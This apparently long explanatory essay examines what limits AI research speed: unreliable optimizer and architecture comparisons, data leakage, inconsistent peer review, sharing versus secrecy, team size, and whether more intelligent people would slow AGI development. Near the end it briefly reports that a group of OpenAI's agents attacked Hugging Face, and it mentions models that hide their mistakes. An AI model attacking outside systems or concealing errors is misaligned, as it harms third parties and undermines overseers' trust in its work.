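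Much of the supposed doubling in speed came from comparing new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. On a model of 100 million parameters, correcting just the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, could double AdamW's speed. The inventors of an optimizer called Soap had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim of a 1.4-times speedup was among the most accurate.

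Muon, the optimizer that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, shows how hard it is to draw practical conclusions even from a careful audit. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that it would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model. But companies kept using it, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. One reason may be that Muon works well with very large batches, which make it easier to divide the work among many chips. This is valuable to a company with thousands of chips but hardly matters to someone with eight. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a test on an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens of text, in which Muon reached a lower loss (prediction error) with batches two and three times as large as in the original AdamW run.

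Other comparisons favour AdamW. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on small models when both optimizers used equal amounts of data. But its extra calculations took over half of the training time, so AdamW did better on language when both had equal training time. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW end up better after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. Even with more careful measurement, a researcher choosing an optimizer has to decide whether she wants to save data, save time or get the best finished model.

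### Nineteen newer changes to the transformer

The problem persists. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated Narang's exercise on models with 1.2 billion parameters, testing 19 changes, most of them newer. They trained the unmodified model three times, and its average score on 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six changes seemed to help, six did harm, and seven made no detectable difference.

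If every change is useless, 19 tests at the usual 5% level still have a 62% chance of producing at least one false success. After Zhao and colleagues allowed for this, only two improvements remained. They then tried the more promising changes on models with 3 billion parameters, and one of those two improvements failed because training broke down in all three attempts.

Strict standards can also reject good ideas. All seven of the promising changes that trained successfully at 3 billion parameters beat the unmodified model. Two of them had made no detectable difference in the smaller model, and one of those two had the best score. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger unmodified model only once, so one unlucky run could have made all seven changes look good.

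More runs would settle the question, but each run at that size takes about three days. Even eight extra runs of the smaller model, about 1,000 chip-hours, would have exceeded the budget. Checking findings rigorously uses some of the compute it is meant to save, so a laboratory has to choose which findings to check.

The same problems affect reinforcement learning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several versions of one small reasoning model that different groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. One group had reported gains of 10% to 15%, but the retest found no significant improvement in its version. Only one version was clearly better than the original model on all the tests.

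AI systems that invent methods can be misled in the same way. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) used a language model to try to improve the best known algorithms for controlling simulated robots. It reported gains on nine tasks, but six of the gains were smaller than the normal variation between runs. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined a common test of whether a model has improved itself, counting the problems it has newly learned to solve. The test detected new abilities in a model that nobody had retrained.

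### Leaked answers

A comparison can also go wrong because information about the test leaks into the training. If one scan of a patient is in the training data and another is in the test data, a model can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 reviews from 17 fields that use machine learning. Every review found leakage, and together they identified errors affecting 329 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound, since they could count only errors that someone had already looked for.

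Most of these papers used machine learning to study something else, so their errors did little to slow AI research. But AI researchers make a similar mistake when they choose a method's settings based on its score on the test data. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric learning papers did this.

### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewers, who could catch weak comparisons before publication, often disagree about which papers to accept. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has twice tested this by giving the same papers to two independent committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed about 23% of 882 papers, compared with an expected 35% if they had accepted the same number at random (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine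 Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, with only three in common. Some of the disagreement was over papers that could reasonably have gone either way, and counting certain near misses as agreement reduces the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%.

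Cortes and Lawrence also counted how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. Reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but rejected papers with higher scores tended to get more citations. Reviewers were apparently better at recognising poor papers than at choosing among good ones, which fits the disagreements over research proposals in TASTE. According to *APRES* (2026), AI reviewers can agree with one another much more than people do, especially when they come from the same family of models. But related models may also miss the same problems. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would make consistent but wrong decisions if both chose papers by the number of references.

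Unreliable reviewing probably causes only short delays, because AI researchers usually post their papers online without waiting for the reviewers' decision. The incentives it creates may do more harm. An author who expects reviewers to reward a large improvement has little reason to spend another week strengthening the method she wants hers to beat.

### What the errors cost

AI companies test published ideas on small models before scaling them up, and they drop many false advances at that stage. Narang and colleagues noted in 2021 that widely used models included few of the proposed changes to the transformer, and Wen and colleagues said much the same about optimizers in 2025. So a false claim will often waste no more than a few small experiments and some of a researcher's time.

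For a rough estimate of the total effect, suppose a company spends a fifth of its experimental compute on testing published ideas, and nine in ten of them fail (both figures are guesses). If every paper were reliable, the company could skip the failures, which would free 18% of its experimental compute and let it run about 22% more useful experiments. If compute has two-thirds of the weight and σ = 1 in the economists' formula, research output would rise by 14%. If research effort triples every year, this would put the company about six weeks ahead. Better methods would achieve less, because some honest findings also fail when a company tries them on its own models.

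False claims also make true ones harder to spot. So many optimizers had been proposed that a company might reasonably have ignored all of them, including the ones that worked. But if methods become three times as efficient every year, a 10% speedup equals only about a month of progress.

A single mistake a company makes about its own largest models can matter more than all the published false advances in the estimate above. The flawed 2020 recipe for balancing model size and data led several companies to train models that were too large on too little text, until other researchers corrected it in 2022. The correction gave a 3.7-fold gain, worth more than a year of progress at the same rate. Outsiders can't tell how many similar errors companies are making now, but extra care would probably help most in the comparisons that determine how a company sets up its largest runs.

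### Could careful inference replace some experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that, besides running cleaner experiments, people could sometimes reach the truth faster than scientific custom allows. In essays collected on the site Read the Sequences, he points out that scientists aren't supposed to care where a hypothesis comes from as long as it passes its tests, but that picking it out from a vast number of alternatives also takes evidence. If one idea in 1,000 would work, singling it out takes about ten bits of information, or the answers to ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A researcher who has narrowed the field to two ideas before running an experiment already has about nine of those bits.

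In *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, Yudkowsky argues that science demands experimental proof because it assumes that individuals reason badly. Someone who reasons well could rely on Bayes' rule instead. She would start with the odds that an idea is right and multiply them by how much more likely the evidence would be if the idea were right than if it were wrong.

For example, suppose a small experiment succeeds 80% of the time when an idea will work at large scale, and 10% of the time when it won't. A success multiplies the odds that the idea will work at large scale by eight. If only one such idea in fifty does, the success raises the probability from 2% to 14%, and the researcher should keep testing even if the result looks good enough to publish. If she had good reasons to start at 40%, the same success raises it to 84%. She might then go straight to a large run instead of spending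 another month on small ones, as a more conventional colleague would.

Yudkowsky accepts that this is harder than ordinary science. In another of the Read the Sequences essays, he writes that an experiment will correct a scientist's mistakes sooner or later, and that "at worst you waste a couple of decades". But a single error in a hundred steps of pure reasoning can lead to any conclusion. Even if each step has a 1% chance of error, about 63% of such arguments will contain at least one. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that people may also estimate the starting odds badly and fail to imagine the alternatives. If the researcher who started at 40% should have started at 2%, her 84% is six times too high.

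Such reasoning seems especially risky to trust in machine learning, because practice has usually been ahead of theory. When Noam Shazeer proposed SwiGLU in 2020, he offered no explanation of why it worked and credited "divine benevolence". Many metric learning papers did explain why their methods should beat the older ones, but Musgrave and colleagues found almost no improvement. If researchers can find convincing reasons for gains that don't exist, their confidence in an untested idea is weak evidence that it will work.

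Theory sometimes explains an existing method well enough to improve on it. Researchers have long used weight decay, which shrinks a model's values slightly at every step of training. The traditional explanation is that it discourages large values, but in many parts of a modern transformer the overall size of the values makes almost no difference to the output. Theorists later found that weight decay controls how fast the values change direction. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, used this theory to design a method called Hyperball, which holds the size constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, it raised Muon's advantage over AdamW from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. Careful measurement had guided their work, since they were trying to fix the shrinking speedups that the 2025 audit had revealed.

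Known theory could also have saved Zhao and colleagues some compute. The change that broke down at 3 billion parameters uses an arrangement that other researchers had shown in 2020 to become unstable in deep networks, so someone who knew that work could have predicted before the first run that the change would probably fail.

Researchers can still use Bayes' rule without a theory of why neural networks learn, as long as they have reasonable starting odds and some idea of how often small experiments mislead. A company that kept a record of every idea it had scaled up could replace the 2%, 80% and 10% in the example with frequencies from that record.

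## Would better collaboration speed up AI research?

A record of which ideas failed at large scale would be useful to other companies too, but companies rarely share such results. Sharing them would save rivals from repeating failures, but it might also lead everyone to copy the same few successes. Experiments with programmers show both effects.

### Sharing during a contest or only at the end

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest for 733 programmers, mathematicians and scientists on TopCoder, a website for programming competitions. Contestants worked on a problem from Harvard Medical School, writing programs to identify the gene segments that made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. An automatic test scored the programs for accuracy and speed.

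Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the contestants into three groups. In the first, people worked alone and saw only one another's scores. In the second, everyone could read every program as soon as it was submitted, and half the prize money went to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used. The third group worked alone for a week and then shared everything. Experts later classified each program's approach by which of ten basic techniques it combined.

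| | No sharing | Sharing in the second week | Constant sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Constant sharing produced the best program with the least work. Participants reported working 10 hours each, compared with 14 without sharing, and there were fewer of them, so the group worked roughly half as many hours in total. Nearly all of them read other people's programs, 34 on average, and they soon concentrated on the more promising approaches.

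But sharing also discouraged people from taking part, and those who did tried fewer approaches. If the best approach had looked poor at first, the group might never have found it. When a week of independent work was followed by a week of sharing, the best program scored only 83. Boudreau and Lakhani tried each rule just once, so a single exceptional programmer could account for that difference. They warn against concluding that sharing generally gives better results, and put more weight on the trade-off between reusing ideas and motivating people to look for them.

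### Small changes and rare leaps

*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) had far more data on open contests, but no closed ones for comparison. It analysed 47,967 entries to 19 week-long contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012. People took part even though others could copy their entries and the prize was something like a T-shirt. This suggests that sharing needn't destroy motivation when the main reward is reputation.

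On average, the best entry in a contest scored 40 times better than the first. Only about 6% of entries took the lead. Among those, small changes to the previous leader outnumbered leaps to a very different program by 16 to 1. But the average successful leap improved the score about eleven times as much as the average successful small change, so leaps accounted for roughly 40% of the progress.

Leaps were also much riskier. Among all entries, small changes outnumbered leaps by only two or three to one, so a leap was five to eight times less likely than a small change to take the lead. Most contestants sensibly copied the leader, and the variety of code shrank as each contest went on. The first rough version of a new approach had to beat a program that many people had already polished. Anyone who wants to replace the transformer has the same difficulty, since thousands of researchers have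 spent nine years improving it.

Copying also combined more ideas than any one contestant could have. Entries that took the lead contained code from 19 people on average, although contestants usually copied directly from only two or three earlier entries. The NanoGPT speedrun works in much the same way. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (2020), a later analysis of the MathWorks contests by the same researchers, concluded that most progress came from people who were willing both to copy and to innovate.

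### Does a group have an intelligence of its own?

Most researchers work in teams, where the quality of the discussion may matter as well as the members' ability. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as individuals do on intelligence tests.

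In the first of two experiments, a single factor explained 43% of the variation in 40 groups' scores. This factor had a correlation of 0.52 with how well the groups then played checkers against a computer, compared with 0.18 for their members' average intelligence. The second experiment included a design task modelled on a research and development problem. Intelligence predicted how well people did this task alone (0.33), but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict how well the group did it (0.18). Groups had more of the general ability when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when the conversation wasn't dominated by a few people.

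If so, a laboratory might gain more from improving its meetings than from hiring more intelligent staff. But the first experiment had 40 groups, so its measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.14 to 0.47. The experiment therefore can't rule out a considerable effect of members' intelligence.

Later studies disagree about how much a group's performance depends on its members' individual ability. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) found that individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general group ability, which depended most on how the members worked together and next on their individual skill. Rowe, Hattie and Munro object in *High-performing teams* that this analysis left out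 other published studies, most of which had reached different conclusions. In their own study of 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley revise the theory, concluding that the same 22 studies support a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

For a laboratory, the number of factors matters less than whether changing how a team works would improve its research. Woolley and colleagues compared groups that already differed, and didn't test whether getting people to take more equal turns speaking raises a group's ability. Their groups also worked together for at most five hours, whereas a research team has months to learn who knows what and whose judgment to trust.

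### Small teams or large ones?

Large teams can bring more kinds of knowledge to a problem, but they might also be more cautious. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) covers more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Wu and colleagues called a paper disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, as though it had made that work unnecessary. People working alone were as likely as five-person teams to write a very highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person and allowed for differences in content. Computer science was an exception, which they attribute to their database leaving out conference papers, the form in which AI researchers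 publish much of their work.

A flaw in the measure may explain most of the result for papers. The formula is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6, B is 4 and R is 10, the score is 0.1. If the paper had listed twenty more references, some later papers would move from F to B, and many more would count towards R. If F, B and R were then 4, 6 and 90, the score would fall to −0.02, although the discovery is the same.

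In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) found that larger teams list more references. When they randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, the larger teams scored as more disruptive. They got the same result with a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time. The new measure reliably ranks recognised breakthroughs, such as Nobel Prize-winning papers, above ordinary papers. The old measure ranked the journal *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year below ordinary papers more often than above them.

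Large teams' advantage may come from money, equipment or choice of topic, so adding people to a team wouldn't necessarily make its work more original. Huang and Xie didn't re-examine patents or software, and some AI research is more like software development than like writing papers. But a laboratory no longer has good statistical grounds for breaking up its large teams just to get more original papers.

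### Is AI research too crowded?

A field can have too many papers even if its teams are the right size. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations and the least-cited half received 44%. At 100,000 papers a year, those shares were 16.7% and just over 20%. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large fields.

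Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on familiar work, and that when many new ideas arrive at once, they prevent one another from gradually gaining attention. They also report that large fields publish a smaller proportion of disruptive papers, but that finding uses the measure Huang and Xie criticise. The figures on citation shares don't use it, but they measure what researchers pay attention to, not how fast they make discoveries.

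Attention in AI has narrowed too. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao et al., 2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured how unequally papers' main keywords were distributed, on a scale where 0 means every keyword is equally common. The figure had barely changed for decades, but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared. AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%, and 54% of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5.

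Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would come from. They counted every noun in a paper's summary as an idea, and found that the number of ideas in use rose after AlexNet and after the transformer but later fell both times, more sharply the second time. They say there is too little evidence to be sure about the period since large language models took off.

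Counting nouns is a crude way to measure ideas, because two papers that both mention transformers may be about completely different ideas. Concentrating research on a popular approach can also be efficient if that approach is the best one available. AI methods became several times as efficient every year while research was narrowing, so any harm hasn't shown up in the usual measures of progress. But those measures wouldn't reveal whether researchers are neglecting something better than the transformer.

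Clearer writing might help good papers get noticed. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) found that the most-cited tenth of papers at the NeurIPS conference were easier to read than the least-cited tenth on 12 of 15 measures. This may be because better researchers are also better writers, but shorter sentences save readers time either way.

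### How long secrets last

AI companies publish less about their best methods than they once did. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although its criteria also changed.

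Competitors can often work out a secret within months. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, without explaining how to train one. The following January, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. The paper also described two approaches that hadn't worked, which could save other researchers from trying them in the same way. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar method the same week.

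DeepSeek also made R1 an open-weight model, so anyone can download its adjustable values. Outsiders can study and improve a model with open weights, but they learn less about how to make the next one than they would from a good paper, because the weights don't record failed experiments.

Researchers also take their knowledge of those failures with them when they change jobs. California doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67% of its employees for at least two years and Anthropic 80%.

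Even short delays in sharing discoveries can matter if companies build on one another's work. Suppose that each advance takes eight months of research and depends on the previous one, which a different company made. If competitors need another four months to learn how each advance works, the field makes one advance a year. With immediate publication, it makes one every eight months, so progress is 50% faster. If each company can instead keep building on its own discoveries, the gain is much smaller, and most of it goes to the companies that are behind.

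### Repeated work and independent attempts

Secrecy also makes companies repeat one another's experiments, which economic models of research often leave out. In a made-up example, 10 of 100 plausible ideas would work, and each of five companies has enough compute to test 20. If the companies choose at random and keep their results secret, on average they test about 67 different ideas between them and find 6.7 of the ones that work, but each company knows of only two. If they divided up the list and shared the results, every company would know of all ten.

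However, experiments can give the wrong result. Suppose a company fails to recognise a good idea half the time, perhaps because of a bug or poor settings. If the companies divide up the list, they find only five good ideas, because nobody retests the ideas that failed. The five secretive companies together find about four, since more than one company tests some of the ideas. Each company would still be much better off sharing, because it would know about five good ideas instead of one. But the industry as a whole would discover only slightly more, and it might miss an important idea because everyone trusted a single failed test.

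Published mistakes can spread in the same way. Several companies followed the flawed 2020 recipe for balancing model size and data because it was public. Openness also helped to correct the error, since the researchers who found a better balance in 2022 published that too. If the 2020 recipe had stayed secret, fewer companies would have followed it, but fewer outsiders could have found the mistake.

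Rivalry gives companies a reason to pay for research. If competitors could use every discovery immediately, a company might spend less on research, much as contestants worked less when others could copy their programs. The effect may be weaker for AI companies, because copying a training method doesn't give a competitor the data centre needed to use it at full scale. A company with more chips could still outperform its competitors after publishing, but a small company whose only advantage is a new idea would have much more to lose.

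### When to share and when to work apart

Sharing seems to help most when researchers can check quickly whether a change is an improvement. Both sets of contests had automatic scores, so contestants could see which programs were worth copying. Much routine AI research, such as making training code faster or choosing data for a small model, can also be checked quickly. A company has little reason to hide this kind of work from its own staff.

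Sharing early scores is riskier when they predict the final result poorly, as with a design that works well only at large scale. If every team sees the same disappointing small experiment, they may all abandon the idea. It could be better for a few teams to work separately at first and then share enough detail for the others to judge whether an idea was bad or just badly tested.

James Evans, who worked on both the team-size and field-size studies, recommends something similar for science as a whole. He says in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should behave more like venture capitalists and support many small, "largely disconnected efforts", most of which will fail. Huang and Xie's results weaken the case for small teams but not for disconnected ones, because large teams can also pursue different ideas.

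Independent attempts become less practical as experiments grow. If a company has enough chips for only one very large training run, it has to choose one design beforehand instead of letting five teams each try their favourite at that scale. Ideally, it chooses after the teams have tested their designs separately at smaller sizes and everyone has seen the results.

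## Would better reasoners choose to go more slowly?

Better researchers would bring AGI forward only if they chose to work on it. Someone who judges risks well might decide that AGI is too dangerous to build yet, and refuse to help, campaign for regulation or look for another way to get the benefits. Benson-Tilsen hopes that amplifying human intelligence would prevent a disaster with AGI, and has written one essay on why it might and another on why it might make a disaster more likely.

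Both essays assume that AGI will kill everyone unless people first solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The second also assumes a large increase in intelligence, perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, available to anyone who wants it. The essays are still useful to a reader who thinks the danger is much smaller, because they are mainly about which kinds of work more capable people would speed up.

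### Why more intelligence might reduce the danger

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that people want AGI mostly for what it might bring, such as cures for diseases and cheap energy. If millions of geniuses were already producing these things, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI. He also thinks more intelligent research leaders would be quicker to see the danger, just as someone familiar with exponential growth would be quicker to fear a new epidemic. He adds that researchers who now dismiss their critics as ignorant would find that harder if many obviously more capable and better-informed people agreed with the critics.

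The argument about abundance seems incomplete, because cures for cancer wouldn't remove a company's hope of profit or a government's fear that a rival will get AGI first. The other two arguments depend on more capable people agreeing about the danger, but so far very capable people have disagreed. Hinton and LeCun shared computing's most prestigious award for their work on neural networks, yet Hinton warns that AI could wipe out humanity and LeCun dismisses the idea.

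### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument starts from the claim that making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger. He also finds it implausible that the present level of intelligence is the safest one. He concludes that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger.

This applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006 as a check on bias towards the status quo. Under the test, anyone who thinks that either raising or lowering some quantity would be bad should explain why the current level is best. Benson-Tilsen admits that his version isn't really a proof.

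His first answer is open to dispute because it assumes much of what he wants to prove. People may be only just clever enough to build AGI but not clever enough to control it. If so, less intelligent people would be safer from AGI, because they would take longer to build it or never manage to. They would handle nuclear weapons and epidemics worse, but his conclusion is about AGI.

The second line of argument has a different problem, which is that the present level of intelligence could be the safest for now simply because laws, schools and governments have adapted to it. Benson-Tilsen raises this objection himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, saying that a fast change could disrupt whatever ability society has to regulate dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord also accepted the drawbacks of a transition as a legitimate reason not to change. But this argument is stronger against sudden change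 than against gradual change, and children with amplified intelligence would take decades to grow up.

The test also can't show how the danger changes over a wide range of intelligence. The danger might rise with intelligence up to some point and fall beyond it. If people today are below that point, a few extra IQ points would increase the danger, but fifty might greatly reduce it.

### Exploratory research and large training runs

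The second essay lists every reason Benson-Tilsen could think of why amplification might do harm, including some he doesn't believe. He divides AI research into "Blue" and "Red". Blue research looks for new concepts, often with ordinary computers and a lot of discussion. Red research takes ideas that have already shown promise and scales them up in very large training runs. He thinks that Red research is more likely at any given moment to set off a sudden leap in AI abilities, but that Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

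Exploratory research is held back more by a lack of difficult ideas than by a lack of money or routine labour, so abler people would speed it up more than they would other research. It may also appeal to them because it is ambitious, technical and possible to do with few colleagues. How much this matters depends on whether strong AI needs new ideas.

Large-scale research gains less directly, since it depends more on chips and money. But it offers high salaries and prestige, so it could attract many amplified people, and any success would bring in more investment. Companies might also hurry for fear that amplified people would overtake or stop them. Benson-Tilsen points out that people have kept going into large-scale research despite prominent warnings about it. He suspects that amplified children who grow up with the same warnings and salaries would too.

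Governments can detect a large data centre by its chips and energy use, but they can't easily detect, or even define, exploratory research. Improving human reasoning would therefore give the largest direct boost to the work that is hardest to regulate.

Benson-Tilsen argues that regulation itself would gain less, because it is limited by the time people need rather than by ideas. Someone has to explain the danger to the public and to legislators, who must then take it in and negotiate, and most of these people are already alive and would not have their reasoning improved. Even a modest speedup could therefore let AI research escape regulation altogether. Suppose that at the present pace AGI is 20 years away and an effective treaty is 16 years away. If abler researchers work a third faster while the diplomats take as long as before, AGI arrives in 15 years, a year before the treaty.

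Regulating AGI, though, probably requires ideas that nobody has had yet. Governments would have to verify that a rival wasn't secretly training a model, which is partly a technical problem. Benson-Tilsen writes in his first essay that nobody knows how to persuade almost everyone not to build AGI for a century. If he is right, one good idea from an amplified diplomat or engineer might bring the treaty forward by several years.

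### Foresight and trial and error

In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), Bostrom called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, making people more intelligent would speed up nearly everything, including AI. In his 2014 book of the same name, he argued that such enhancement could still make the arrival of AI safer. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's reconstruction of the book's argument, describes cognitive enhancement as dangerous because it is a path to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond today's human level), but useful because it prepares people to control a superintelligence.

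Bostrom is hopeful because intelligence helps more with some problems than with others. Engineers can solve many problems by building something, watching it fail and trying again. Each trial takes time, however clever the engineer is. But if the first failure of a superintelligent AI could leave no chance to try again, people have to work out in advance what might go wrong, and that depends more on the quality of their thinking.

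If better reasoning speeds up safety research more than AI research, the size of that difference can decide whether the safety work is finished in time. Suppose again that AGI is 20 years away, and that learning to make it safe will take 25. If better reasoning doubles the speed of both, AGI arrives after 10 years and the safety work is ready after 12.5, so the disaster still happens, only sooner. But suppose that half the time in AI research is spent waiting for experiments, while safety research is all thinking. If people think twice as fast, AGI takes 15 years and the safety work takes 12.5, so it is ready in time.

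Benson-Tilsen's second essay gives reasons to doubt that safety research would gain so much. The most important safety problems may appear only in an actual AGI, so researchers have less to work on beforehand. A new training method can be combined with many designs and datasets, whereas a new idea about safety often just rules out some possible solutions. Researchers also need to understand those constraints before they can contribute, which makes the work hard to divide. Safety research may also depend more on patience, humility and a willingness to look for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ measures poorly.

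He concludes that safety research would benefit mainly from extremely intelligent people, while research on AI's capabilities would also benefit from somewhat more intelligent ones. If so, a small increase in intelligence might be worse than none, and embryo selection currently offers only small gains. But a small increase would also produce some extremely intelligent people, so it would help safety research too.

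Safety research may no longer depend mostly on foresight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On his account, safety researchers now need time for experiments at least as much as they need cleverness. Those experiments would help little if, as Benson-Tilsen believes, present models don't have the problems that matter most. Foresight would also matter more again if AI starts to improve very quickly, because there may be no time for slow trial and error, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns.

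### Advancing some kinds of knowledge first

Better reasoners could choose to slow down only some research. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is to hold back technologies that increase the danger to humanity and speed up those that reduce it. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked on AI risk, applied the same idea to knowledge in general and called it "differential intellectual progress". They wanted knowledge of how to make AI safe to advance faster than knowledge of how to make it powerful. A researcher who agreed might switch from looking for cheaper ways to train models to studying why models sometimes hide their mistakes.

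This principle is hard to apply because some knowledge makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This made models better behaved but also much more useful, and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Someone choosing problems by this principle has to predict how other people will use the answers, which may be harder than solving the problems.

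Muehlhauser himself later expected cognitive enhancement to do more harm than good, according to *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book. His main reason was Yudkowsky's argument that economic growth increases the risk from AI. The discussion's opening post takes the opposite view of growth. Muehlhauser also pointed out that being smarter is different from being more rational.

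### More capable, but wiser?

Benson-Tilsen similarly suggests that raising people's IQ without making them wiser might be like suddenly giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. That child would be a disaster, whereas one given both would do little damage.

The analogy probably exaggerates the danger, because intelligence isn't much like muscle. Adults avoid breaking things partly because they can foresee the consequences, and intelligence helps with that. But wisdom also includes caring about the consequences for other people, and a higher IQ might not make someone care more.

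One commenter on the second essay thought the evidence was already discouraging. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people had IQs above 145, and objected that almost none of them were trying to do anything about the danger from AI. The estimate is probably too high, as another commenter pointed out. A larger problem is that these people could be much more likely than others to work on AI safety even if almost none of them did. If, to use made-up numbers, one in 10,000 of them worked on it and only one in a million of everyone else did, they would be a hundred times as likely to do so. A better test would be whether the ratio of people working on safety to people working on capabilities rises with intelligence, but nobody in the discussion had figures for that.

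A wise person might also choose speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a later part of Bostrom's chapter, notes that concern for people alive now favours reaching superintelligence sooner, since they may die waiting. About 60 million people, roughly 0.7% of the world's 8 billion, die each year. If AGI would end nearly all of these deaths, a very generous assumption, then a year's delay helps the present population only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

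Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a year of extra work would cut that chance by a tenth, should want the delay, but someone who starts from 2% and agrees about everything else should not. Counting future generations makes delay look much better, because a catastrophe would prevent all of their lives. So two people can reason equally well and still disagree about the right speed, because they start from different estimates or care about different people.

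### Building what they warn about

Many able people already work on AI while warning that it could be disastrous. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter saying that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. It didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text.

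Amodei is the clearest example. In his September essay, he wrote that companies must slow how quickly they improve AI models. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He hopes a successful and careful company will push its competitors to be careful too, though he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

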